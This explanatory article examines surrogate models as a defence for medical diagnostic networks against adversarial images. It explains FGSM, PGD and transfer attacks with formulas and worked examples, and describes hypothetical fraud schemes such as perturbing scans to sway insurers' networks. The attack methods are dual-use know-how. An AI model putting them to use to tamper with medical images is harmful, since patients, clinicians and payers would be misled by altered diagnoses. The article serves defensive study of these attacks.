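# Surrogate models as a defence for medical AI against adversarial attacks

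## What is a surrogate model, and why put one beside a diagnostic network?

A surrogate model is a model built to behave like another model already in use. In medical AI, the model in use is a diagnostic network, a neural network that reads a scan, a photograph or a patient record and gives a diagnosis. A hospital or software vendor can run a surrogate beside the diagnostic network and compare their outputs to try to detect inputs that someone has tampered with. An attacker can also build a surrogate and use it to prepare the tampering without touching the real system. Both uses depend on the fact that a change too small for a person to see can change a network's answer, a weakness researchers have studied in image classifiers since 2013.

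In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect referable diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes, at grade 2 or worse) in photographs of the retina. It classified 91.0% of unaltered test photographs correctly. The researchers then used full access to the network to alter the photographs by amounts they judged imperceptible. Accuracy fell to 0%, so every diseased eye was classified as healthy and every healthy eye as diseased, with an average confidence of 100%. The same attack reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 0% for a network that detected collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and from 87.6% to 0% for one that detected melanoma in skin photographs. All three were research models trained on public data, though the team copied the designs of well-known medical systems.

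### Building an adversarial example

Each altered photograph was an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, put the definition formally:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

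Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $\delta$ is the change and $\hat{x}$ is the result. The network is $f$, with learned weights $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct diagnosis. The function $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Dong and colleagues mostly use the largest change to any single pixel as the distance (the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$), so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

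The attacker still has to find a $\delta$ that works. Training a network means reducing a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Training software computes how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss responds to each pixel, a list of slopes called the gradient and written $\nabla_x L$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

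$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1 (or 0 for a flat one). Every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose a toy network takes three pixels, computes a score $s = 4x_1 - 6x_2 + 5x_3 - 2.5$, and converts it to a probability of disease, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A diseased eye gives the pixels (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 2.0 − 2.4 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.1 and the probability is 0.525, so the network correctly classifies the eye as diseased. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the pixel weights, or −0.475 × (4, −6, 5) = (−1.900, 2.850, −2.375). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1). Moving each pixel by $\epsilon = 0.02$ in the direction of its sign gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.58). The score becomes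 1.92 − 2.52 + 2.90 − 2.5 = −0.2 and the probability drops to 0.45, so the network now classifies the eye as healthy, although each pixel has moved by only 2% of its range.

That toy image sat close to the dividing line, but a real image can be pushed across from further away because it has far more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so if the weights averaged only 0.01 in size, a budget of 0.02 would shift the score by about 30. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs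 of everyday objects, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raised one deep network's error rate to 87.15%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, and it is the method behind the retinal result. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with the gradient taken afresh at each new image, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

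Here $t$ is the step number, $\alpha$ is the step size, usually smaller than $\epsilon$, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. $\Pi$ is projection, which moves an image that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. In the toy example with $\alpha = 0.01$, two steps reach (0.48, 0.42, 0.58). A third would take the first pixel to 0.47, but projection would return it to 0.48. PGD does no better than FGSM there because the toy network is linear. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so recomputing them helps.

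Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images of everyday subjects or handwritten digits. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. This is why many tests of defences use it. Finlayson and colleagues needed only 20 steps and a budget of 0.02 for their PGD attack.

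### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows these weights and everything else about the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the network's internals but may still be able to submit images and read the answers. A grey-box attack falls between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture or have similar training data but not know the weights.

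In healthcare, these levels roughly correspond to a person's role. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, assigns white-box knowledge to the company that hosts a model in the cloud. Clinicians can usually query a model but not look inside it. The review assigns grey-box or black-box knowledge to outside criminals.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider black-box attacks the most realistic threat to medical imaging. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the diagnostic network's gradients, so the usual method is to train a surrogate, run FGSM or PGD on it, and submit the resulting images to the diagnostic network. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Authors use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. Finlayson and colleagues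 described their second attack as black-box, and it cut the AUC (explained below) to under 0.10 on all three kinds of image. They crafted it on a model with the same architecture as the target, however, so it is grey-box by the definitions here.

### Surrogates in defence and attack

Bortsova and colleagues use "surrogate model" for the attacker's copy, as most of the attack literature does. A surrogate can also belong to the defender, so it helps to state each time whose it is. Some authors write "substitute" or "shadow model" for the same thing, but in privacy research a shadow model is one that an attacker trains to infer whose records were in another model's training data. "Surrogate" also has a separate meaning in medicine, where a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial is a measurement, such as tumour size on a scan, that stands in for how patients fare.

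A defender can use a surrogate to screen inputs. Each image goes to both the diagnostic network and the surrogate, and software computes a disagreement score, which measures how far apart their outputs are. If the score passes a set threshold, the image goes to a person. This is meant to catch attacks because an attacker tunes the altered image to one network's slopes, and another model's slopes will differ.

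The toy example shows how a surrogate can reveal tampering and how it can miss it. A surrogate with the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - x_3 - 2.4$ gives 0.1 on the untouched image, the same as the diagnostic network. On the altered image it gives 0.14 and still classifies the image as "diseased", so its disagreement with the network reveals the tampering. Another surrogate, $3x_1 - 5x_2 + 6x_3 - 3.0$, has weights closer to the network's. It also gives 0.1 on the untouched image, but it gives −0.18 on the altered one, so its diagnosis changes along with the network's and comparing the two would reveal nothing. A surrogate that copies the network closely may therefore inherit its weakness, while one that copies it loosely will disagree with it on many images that nobody has altered. The case for the defence depends mostly on how far real networks avoid this problem, which has to be tested by experiment.

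A surrogate can also help to neutralise an attack. Dong and colleagues describe defences that process images before they reach the diagnostic network, to remove adversarial changes while leaving clean images unchanged. When a network does this processing, it is called a denoiser. The training method they describe passes gradients back through the diagnostic network. A hospital cannot do that with a sealed product, but a surrogate could supply the gradients instead.

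Hospitals have practical reasons to prefer a defence outside the network. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers retrain the network on adversarial examples. Only someone with access to the weights can do this, and Finlayson and colleagues noted that gains in robustness have tended to reduce accuracy, which is hard to justify to patients who aren't being targeted. They also observed that hospital software changes slowly. In 2013 most American hospitals still coded diagnoses with a scheme published in 1978. However, Bortsova and colleagues warned that attackers who know about a defence can often make it useless, and this applies to surrogates too.

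Two rates measure how well a screen works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs it flags. If a screen flags 90 of 100 adversarial scans and 50 of 1,000 unaltered ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

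For a diagnostic network, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every sick patient scores below every healthy one. The AUC does not depend on any one threshold. The retinal network's AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.000 under the white-box attack. For a screen, the AUC measures how well the disagreement score ranks altered images above unaltered ones.

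### Who would attack, and where

Finlayson and colleagues based their case on financial incentives. They cited an estimate of up to 272 billion dollars for medical fraud in 2011, and they expected American insurers to start asking for a network's confirmation before paying for some procedures. A dermatologist who profits from needless surgery could then perturb photographs of borderline moles until the insurer's network classified them as melanoma. A company running a cancer trial could perturb chest scans so that a network measured a better response to the company's drug. An insurer might perturb retinal images so that mild disease falls below the level at which it has to pay for an operation. Chang and colleagues added that patients may want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list.

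A fraudster who submitted a sick person's picture could be caught, because X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, and an insurer's software could check each one against the patient's earlier images. A perturbed image of the right patient passes that check. In borderline cases, even an expert reviewer would struggle to say that the network's diagnosis was wrong.

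These schemes are all conjecture, and Finlayson and colleagues list them under the heading "Hypothetical examples". Healthcare fraud itself is well documented. Chang and colleagues cite a recent American prosecution of 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, over 1.6 billion dollars in actual losses, though they cite it as fraud and not as an attack on a model. A dishonest clinic has little reason to learn PGD while false billing works, but the motive should strengthen as payers and regulators hand decisions to networks.

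An attacker also needs access to the image. A scanner or camera usually produces a file in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. The file goes to an archive, and from there to doctors' workstations and diagnostic software. Someone inside the hospital could alter it at several of these points, as could an intruder after a breach. Finlayson and colleagues also imagined tampering before the file exists, with an ophthalmologist fixing a small printed pattern to the camera lens. Their digital version of such a patch was plainly visible, but it cut accuracy on retinal photographs to 0.3%, while an ordinary patch taken from a real photograph left accuracy at 78.5%.

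The archives are often poorly protected. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a study by a security vendor, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 DICOM servers reachable from the public internet in November and December 2025. Five of them used the port reserved for encrypted traffic. Such counts can include decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) addresses this with an internet-wide scan designed to separate real deployments from artefacts. Huq and Alves also filtered for decoys, so the true number seems to be in the thousands, even if it is not exactly 3,627. They did not connect to the servers, and they list image manipulation as a possible attack, not one they observed.

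Scans can also be manipulated without adversarial examples. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes tampering with a scan's medical content to deceive radiologists as well as software. A defender's surrogate offers little protection against this, since a good copy of the diagnostic network would read a forged tumour the same way the network does.

A limited search of news from June to December 2026 found no report of an adversarial example used against a clinical system. That is weak evidence of safety. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe (*Radiology vs. ransomware*, 2026) that there are no published data on successful attacks of any kind against hospital radiology departments. An attack that leaves a normal-looking image would also be among the hardest to notice.

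The nearest event to an adversarial attack on medical AI is a break-in. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents in September 2026 to find a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a server on which research teams label scans and train imaging models. The agents gained full control of one university's server. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, places the targets in East Asia. The operator had asked the agents to find a way into the machine, not to alter scans, and neither account describes a clinical system. Still, an intruder with full control could copy any model weights and training images stored there, and would then have what a white-box attack requires.

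## How does a defender build a surrogate of a diagnostic network?

A defender builds a surrogate by running a set of scans through the diagnostic network, recording the outputs, and training a second model to reproduce them. The defender then checks how often the two models agree on other scans. The result depends a good deal on who builds the surrogate. A vendor has the network's weights, its internal activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) and usually the images it was trained on. A hospital that has bought the network as a sealed device can only submit scans and read the outputs, which may be a probability for each diagnosis or just a single label.

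### Choosing the scans and recording the outputs

The defender should train the surrogate on scans that resemble those the network will read in use. A radiologist doesn't need to diagnose them, since the network supplies the answers. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes an experiment on a network that classifies microscope images of tissue. Surrogates trained on its answers to everyday photographs and a different set of tissue images classified only 37% to 40% of the original kind of image correctly.

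A vendor also has to decide whether to reuse the network's own training images. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained groups of networks on half of the images, then trained copies on the same half, the other half, or both. Copies trained on the other half agreed with the originals more often than copies trained on the same half, and copies trained on both agreed most often. A hospital's scans are normally new to the device, so the hospital is at no disadvantage here.

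The form of the recorded outputs, whether probabilities or only labels, matters more. *CaBaGe* (2024) presents a method for copying a network with computer-generated images. Its copy of a CIFAR-10 network agreed with the original on 97.3% of test images when it learned from probabilities, and on 91.0% when it learned from labels alone. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 89.6% and 70.5%. In both cases, the copy disagreed with the original roughly three times as often when it learned from labels alone.

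### Training on softened probabilities

Researchers call this kind of copying knowledge distillation. The diagnostic network is the "teacher" and the defender's surrogate is the "student".

A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$ for each diagnosis $j$ and converts the scores to probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$, usually greater than 1, which makes the probabilities more even:

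$$p_j^{\tau}(x) = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Suppose a network reads a lung ultrasound and gives a score of 4 to COVID-19, 2 to bacterial pneumonia and 0 to a healthy lung. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $\tau = 4$ they are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, so the network's ranking of the two less likely answers carries more weight in training. If $q_j^{\tau}$ stands for the surrogate's softened probabilities, the distillation loss is

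$$L_{\mathrm{KD}}(x) = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{\tau}(x)\,\log q_j^{\tau}(x)$$

The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. In the example, a surrogate with the same scores (4, 2, 0) has a loss of 16.3, and one with the last two scores swapped (4, 0, 2) has a loss of 17.3. Both surrogates choose COVID-19 with the same confidence, so a loss based on labels alone would be the same for both.

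A hospital that can see every probability can soften them itself by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. It can't do this if the device gives only a label.

Developers often mix in a second loss that rewards the student for matching the true diagnosis, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{true}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathrm{KD}}$$

This makes sense when the aim is an accurate model. *Ultrasound-based breast nodule malignancy diagnosis using CNN enhanced by knowledge distillation*, for example, describes using distillation to improve accuracy with few images. For a screen, $\alpha$ should probably be zero or close to it. Training on true diagnoses pushes the surrogate to disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, and each disagreement would set off an alarm on an unaltered scan. Stanton and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero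 in their main experiments because they wanted to measure copying alone.

### Fidelity and the false-alarm floor

Fidelity is the share of $n$ held-out scans on which the two models give the same top diagnosis:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j p_j(x_i) = \arg\max_j q_j(x_i)\Big]$$

The term after the sum is 1 when the diagnoses match and 0 when they differ. If software flags every difference of diagnosis, the false-positive rate is exactly $1 - F$. For example, if the surrogate agrees with the network on 96 of 100 clean scans, the software will flag the other 4. At 500 scans a day, that is about 20 false alarms. The hospital can reduce false alarms by flagging only large differences in probability, but this also lowers the detection rate.

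A test on 100 scans is also too small to estimate the floor precisely. With 4 disagreements in 100, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity, which is how often a surrogate agrees with the original network. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They disagree on 1% of cases if the better model merely corrects some of the other's errors, but on 19% if they never err on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that disagreement can reach, but not exceed, the sum of the two error rates. Medical studies of distillation do not always report fidelity. *A Lightweight Breast Cancer Mass Classification Model* describes testing whether students and teachers differed significantly in accuracy, which is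 reasonable for someone who wants a smaller model but does not show how often the two disagree.

High fidelity doesn't prove that the surrogate has learned anything specific to the network. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a control student trained by a different teacher.

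As with the toy surrogates, fidelity on clean scans doesn't show how the surrogate and the diagnostic network will behave on altered ones. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives a real example in which teacher and student both classified a handwritten digit as a 3, but after a slight alteration, only the student classified it as an 8.

### How closely surrogates copy in practice

Stanton and colleagues trained students that agreed with a small teacher on over 99% of test images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. Agreement reached at most 86% when the teacher averaged the outputs of five networks. The control students often agreed with the teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so it seems that much of the agreement came from both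 models being right.

More training helped only a little. In a simpler CIFAR-100 experiment, going from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%. Starting the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights worked when the teacher's share was large enough. With 25% or less of the teacher in the blend, the student still disagreed significantly with the teacher, but with 37.5%, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%.

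Only a vendor could build a surrogate that closely matches the diagnostic network, and it is doubtful that a vendor should, since such a surrogate would probably share the network's weakness. An exact copy would always agree with the network, so it would raise no false alarms but also detect no attacks.

Newer studies still find the gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the number of non-medical images used for training and found that fidelity always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilled language models can improve at their tasks while their fidelity to the teacher stays low.

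The CIFAR-100 figures are probably too pessimistic for medicine, where a network often chooses between two or three answers instead of 100. *Leveraging Different Learning Styles for Improved Knowledge Distillation in Biomedical Imaging* (Niyaz, Sambyal and Bathula, 2022) measured fidelity on microscope images of lymph nodes, which the networks sorted by whether they contained cancer that had spread. It used 20,000 images, a 50-layer teacher and 18-layer students. Students that learned from the finished teacher's predictions agreed with it on 95.6% to 95.8% of test images, so even the closest student disagreed with it on just over 4%. Students that learned from its internal feature maps did no better, at 95.2% to 95.7%, so a vendor's access to activations gave no advantage here. The study had no control student, but the two architectures were each about 94% accurate when trained separately,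 so even unrelated models would have agreed on at least 88% of images.

A vendor can also train the diagnostic network itself so that students can copy it more easily. *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reports that this consistently raised fidelity. This approach, however, changes the product that the screen is supposed to protect.

The closest available test suggests that a hospital might do much worse. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) copied two ultrasound networks using 5,000 images from outside sources and only the top label for each. Depending on the method, fidelity was 66% to 80% for a network that detects gallbladder cancer and 68% to 71% for one that detects COVID-19 in the lungs. At those rates, flagging every scan on which the copy and the original disagree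 would flag between a fifth and a third of all clean scans. A hospital might do better because it can train on scans from its own patients, the same population it will screen, and may have far more than 5,000 of them. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a review, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, which could show a hospital when adding more scans stops helping.

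### Imitating, independent and deliberately different surrogates

Distillation trains a surrogate to imitate the network. It can reach a fairly low floor and needs no diagnoses from doctors, but the surrogate also imitates the network's faults. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a faithful copy should repeat the original's errors, and that more adversarial examples transfer from such a copy to the original.

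The defender can instead train a separate model for the same task, using real diagnoses rather than the network's outputs. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues proposed this for digits and everyday photographs in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018). They asked for two models with similar accuracy but very different structures, so that an attack on one would affect the other differently. Their two CIFAR-10 networks were 92.5% and 92.0% accurate. Based on those figures alone, the networks could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 15.5% of clean images.

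Surrogates trained independently of the diagnostic network can raise many false alarms on real scans. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran five separately trained models beside a sealed commercial device, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that detects bleeding in the brain. At least one of the five disagreed with the device on 1,302 of 2,919 head CT scans (45%). The device was right in 848 of those cases and wrong in 454. Fang and colleagues wanted to catch the device's mistakes, so they could count the 454 as successes, but all 1,302 disagreements would be false alarms in a screen for tampering.

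Fang and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which flagged a scan only if at least three of the five models disagreed with a finding of bleeding, or if all five disagreed with a clear result. Flags on correctly read scans fell to between 0.1% and 1.4%, depending on the device's answer and on how common bleeding was. This rule makes several independent models more practical than one, though an attacker would also need to fool fewer of them to avoid a flag.

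Some of the disagreement between independent models is close to random. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained the same chest X-ray network 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For a given finding on a given X-ray, the highest probability was typically about 12 times the lowest, and the AUC barely reflected this. Averaging ten networks cut the variability by nearly 70%. Averaging may help less when the models were trained on different patients, as a hospital's and a vendor's would be. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), which covers scientific data rather than medical images, averaging networks trained on one sample did not consistently reduce disagreement with models trained on another. Bagging, which trains each network on a different random resample of the data before averaging, reduced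 it in every comparison.

A defender can also train the surrogate to differ from the network on purpose. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, did this with groups of five models. For a pair, their loss becomes

$$J = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln p_y(x) + \ln q_y(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_j p_j(\tilde{x})\, q_j(\tilde{x})$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\tilde{x}$ is the image with random noise added. The first part rewards both models for being right on the clean image. The sum measures their agreement on the noisy one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for it. If both models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same two answers, the sum is 0.82, and if they give them the opposite way round it is 0.18. Bagnall and colleagues trained all their models together. A hospital can't retrain a sealed device, but it could hold the device's recorded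 outputs fixed and train only the surrogate.

This design can keep the models in agreement on clean images while making them disagree on other inputs. The groups flagged 0.9% of clean digits and 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but also 30% of digits and 39% of photographs with harmless random noise added. Such false alarms would be a serious problem in radiology, where low-dose CT scans are noisy even without an attack.

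Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, make the second model differ from the first in another way. One of their methods cuts each image into blocks, shuffles them, and trains the second model on the result, so that its gradients point in different directions from the first model's. A hospital could do this without access to the device's internals. However, they tested the method on digits and small photographs. The position of a shadow on a scan is often part of the diagnosis, so shuffling might reduce accuracy more on scans.

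### What raises the floor in medicine

Small datasets are the most obvious difficulty. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, error detection generally got worse as training data shrank from 18,370 scans to 918, and the benefit of more data began to level off at around 10,000. Few hospitals have that many scans for an uncommon examination. Access to the diagnostic network's probabilities helps most when data is scarce. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained student networks on a tenth of CIFAR-100, and accuracy was 61% with the teacher's probabilities and 35% with true labels. Using only the teacher's top label reduced the gains, especially with little data.

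A surrogate's average fidelity can hide frequent false alarms for patients with rare diseases. If a disease appears in 1 scan in 200 and the surrogate never recognises it, fidelity falls by at most half a percentage point, but the screen flags every patient whose disease the network correctly finds. The problem was milder in the COVID-19 experiment of Raj and colleagues. The original network recognised 83% of COVID-19 scans and one surrogate only 40%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 43% of those scans, although they agreed on 71% of scans overall.

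Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, found the same pattern on chest X-rays. They compared full networks with pruned copies, made by setting the smallest 90% of weights to zero. A vendor could quickly make a surrogate this way. Among the 5% of X-rays on which the full and pruned networks agreed least, the five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common as among the other X-rays, and X-rays showing four or more diseases were 3.2 times as common.

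The false-alarm rate also rises when a network gives several labels per image. A chest X-ray network may give a yes or no for each of 14 findings, so a screen that flags any difference between the models has 14 chances to raise a false alarm. If the models agree 99% of the time on each finding and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all 14 only 87% of the time, and the screen flags 13% of clean X-rays. In practice, disagreements tend to fall on the same difficult images, which would lower that figure somewhat.

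Finally, the floor can change with the patient population. Fang and colleagues found that, among scans without bleeding, brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the image best predicted whether their models agreed with the device. All three can vary between hospitals, depending on how old the patients are or how staff position them in the scanner. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fidelity figure from the vendor's test set, and would have to measure the floor on its own scans before switching the screen on.

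## Why can an attack built on one network fool another?

A transfer attack doesn't require the diagnostic network's weights, because the attacker computes the changes to a scan on a surrogate. Anyone can build a surrogate from public material by downloading a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large set of everyday photographs, and adjusting it to the medical task with large public collections of labelled retinal photographs or chest X-rays. An attacker who can query the diagnostic network can also train a surrogate on that network's answers, much as a hospital would build a defender's surrogate.

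The transfer rate measures how often altered scans that fool the attacker's surrogate also fool the diagnostic network. If 90 altered scans fool the surrogate and 45 of those also fool the diagnostic network, the transfer rate is 50%. Many studies instead report the diagnostic network's accuracy or AUC on altered images, so their results are hard to compare.

### Aligned gradients and nearby boundaries

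Networks trained for the same task tend to respond to similar features, so a change that raises one network's loss often raises another's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out by how much. Let $L$ be the diagnostic network's loss on an image and $L_s$ the loss of the attacker's surrogate. For a small change $\delta_s$, the diagnostic network's loss rises by roughly the change at each pixel times the slope at that pixel, added up over all pixels:

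$$\Delta L \approx \delta_s^\top \nabla_x L$$

Suppose the attacker may move the image a total distance $\epsilon$, measured this time as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes (the $\ell_2$ norm). The best move against the surrogate goes the full distance along the surrogate's own gradient, $\delta_s = \epsilon\, \nabla_x L_s / \lVert \nabla_x L_s \rVert_2$. Substituting this gives

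$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2 \,\cos\varphi, \qquad \cos\varphi = \frac{\nabla_x L_s^\top \nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L_s \rVert_2 \,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise in loss therefore depends on the size of the change, the steepness of the diagnostic network's loss, and how well the gradients line up. A perfect copy has a cosine of 1 and does as much damage as a white-box attack. A cosine of 0 means that the attack does nothing, to this approximation, and a negative cosine means that it makes the correct diagnosis more secure.

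The toy network from the first section had pixel weights of (4, −6, 5). An attacker's surrogate with weights of (3, −5, 6) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. FGSM on this surrogate moves every pixel in the same direction as the white-box attack did, so it produces the same altered image, and the network again classifies the diseased eye as healthy. A surrogate with weights of (3, 4, −1) has a cosine similarity of −0.38 with the network. FGSM on this surrogate gives the pixels (0.48, 0.38, 0.62), which raise the network's score from 0.1 to 0.24, further towards a classification of diseased. Both surrogates gave the untouched image the same score as the network, so the attacker could not have used that score to choose between them.

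Transfer is easier on real images because they have many more pixels. A random change to an image with $n$ values typically has a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ with any given gradient, or about ±0.0026 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 is nearly 40 times as effective as random noise of the same size. White-box attacks also tend to shift the score by more than they need to. In the earlier example of a linear model with 150,528 inputs, a budget of 0.02 shifted the score by about 30. A surrogate that achieved a tenth of this shift would still turn an 82% probability of disease into 18%.

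The formula treats the loss as a straight slope, which is reasonable for small changes and smooth networks. Demontis and colleagues also identified a problem it omits. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss, with peaks that retraining on different images would move. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may not affect the diagnostic network. Simpler surrogates, whose loss varies less, therefore tend to produce attacks that transfer better. The team's experiments supported this analysis but tested evasion attacks on handwritten digits and Android malware, not medical images.

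Transfer can also be explained by decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where a network's answer changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that different kinds of model learn boundaries very close together. For two networks that read handwritten digits, the changes that transferred spanned 25 dimensions, so an attacker had many independent ways to fool both. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the altered image. If the boundaries are close, an image that barely crosses one may not cross the other, but an image pushed well past the first probably will. This is why Demontis and colleagues used attacks that make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, rather than attacks that change the image just enough to fool it.

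### Early tests on medical networks

Finlayson and colleagues tested transfer in 2018 with a surrogate that was close to ideal for the attacker, because it had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the diagnostic network and both started from ImageNet weights. PGD on the surrogate cut the diagnostic network's accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs, compared with 0% for all three in the white-box attack. They noted that nearly all of the most successful published medical networks were adjusted versions of a few ImageNet models, so a real attacker might easily guess the right starting point.

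Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) tested transfer between architectures in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*. They trained three networks, again starting from ImageNet weights, to sort skin photographs into ten classes. MobileNet, a compact network, was 80% accurate on unaltered photographs. FGSM cut this to 21% when the attacker's surrogate was another MobileNet, and to between 28% and 34% when it was one of two larger networks. Inception-v3 held up better, falling from 71% to 45% when the surrogate was another Inception-v3 and to 55% or 57% when it was one of the other architectures.

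Two other attacks in the study transferred much less well. DeepFool, which pushes an image towards the nearest boundary, and a saliency attack, which alters only the most influential pixels, left MobileNet at 66% to 74%. DeepFool's weak results fit the boundary explanation, since an image that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the slightly different boundary of another network.

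Paschali and colleagues also attacked networks that outline structures in brain MRI scans. They measured each outline's overlap with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the attacks, the overlap fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for U-Net, a common design, but only from 0.86 to 0.67 for a DenseNet. Two networks that perform equally well on clean scans can therefore differ substantially in how much a transferred attack harms them.

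### What makes medical attacks transfer

Bortsova and colleagues separated the effects of architecture, starting weights and training data. They used 88,702 retinal photographs labelled for diabetic retinopathy, 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings, and 327,680 small patches from lymph-node slides, some of which showed cancer that had spread. For each kind of image, they trained two standard architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting some networks from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The simulated attacker could alter images but could not query the diagnostic network.

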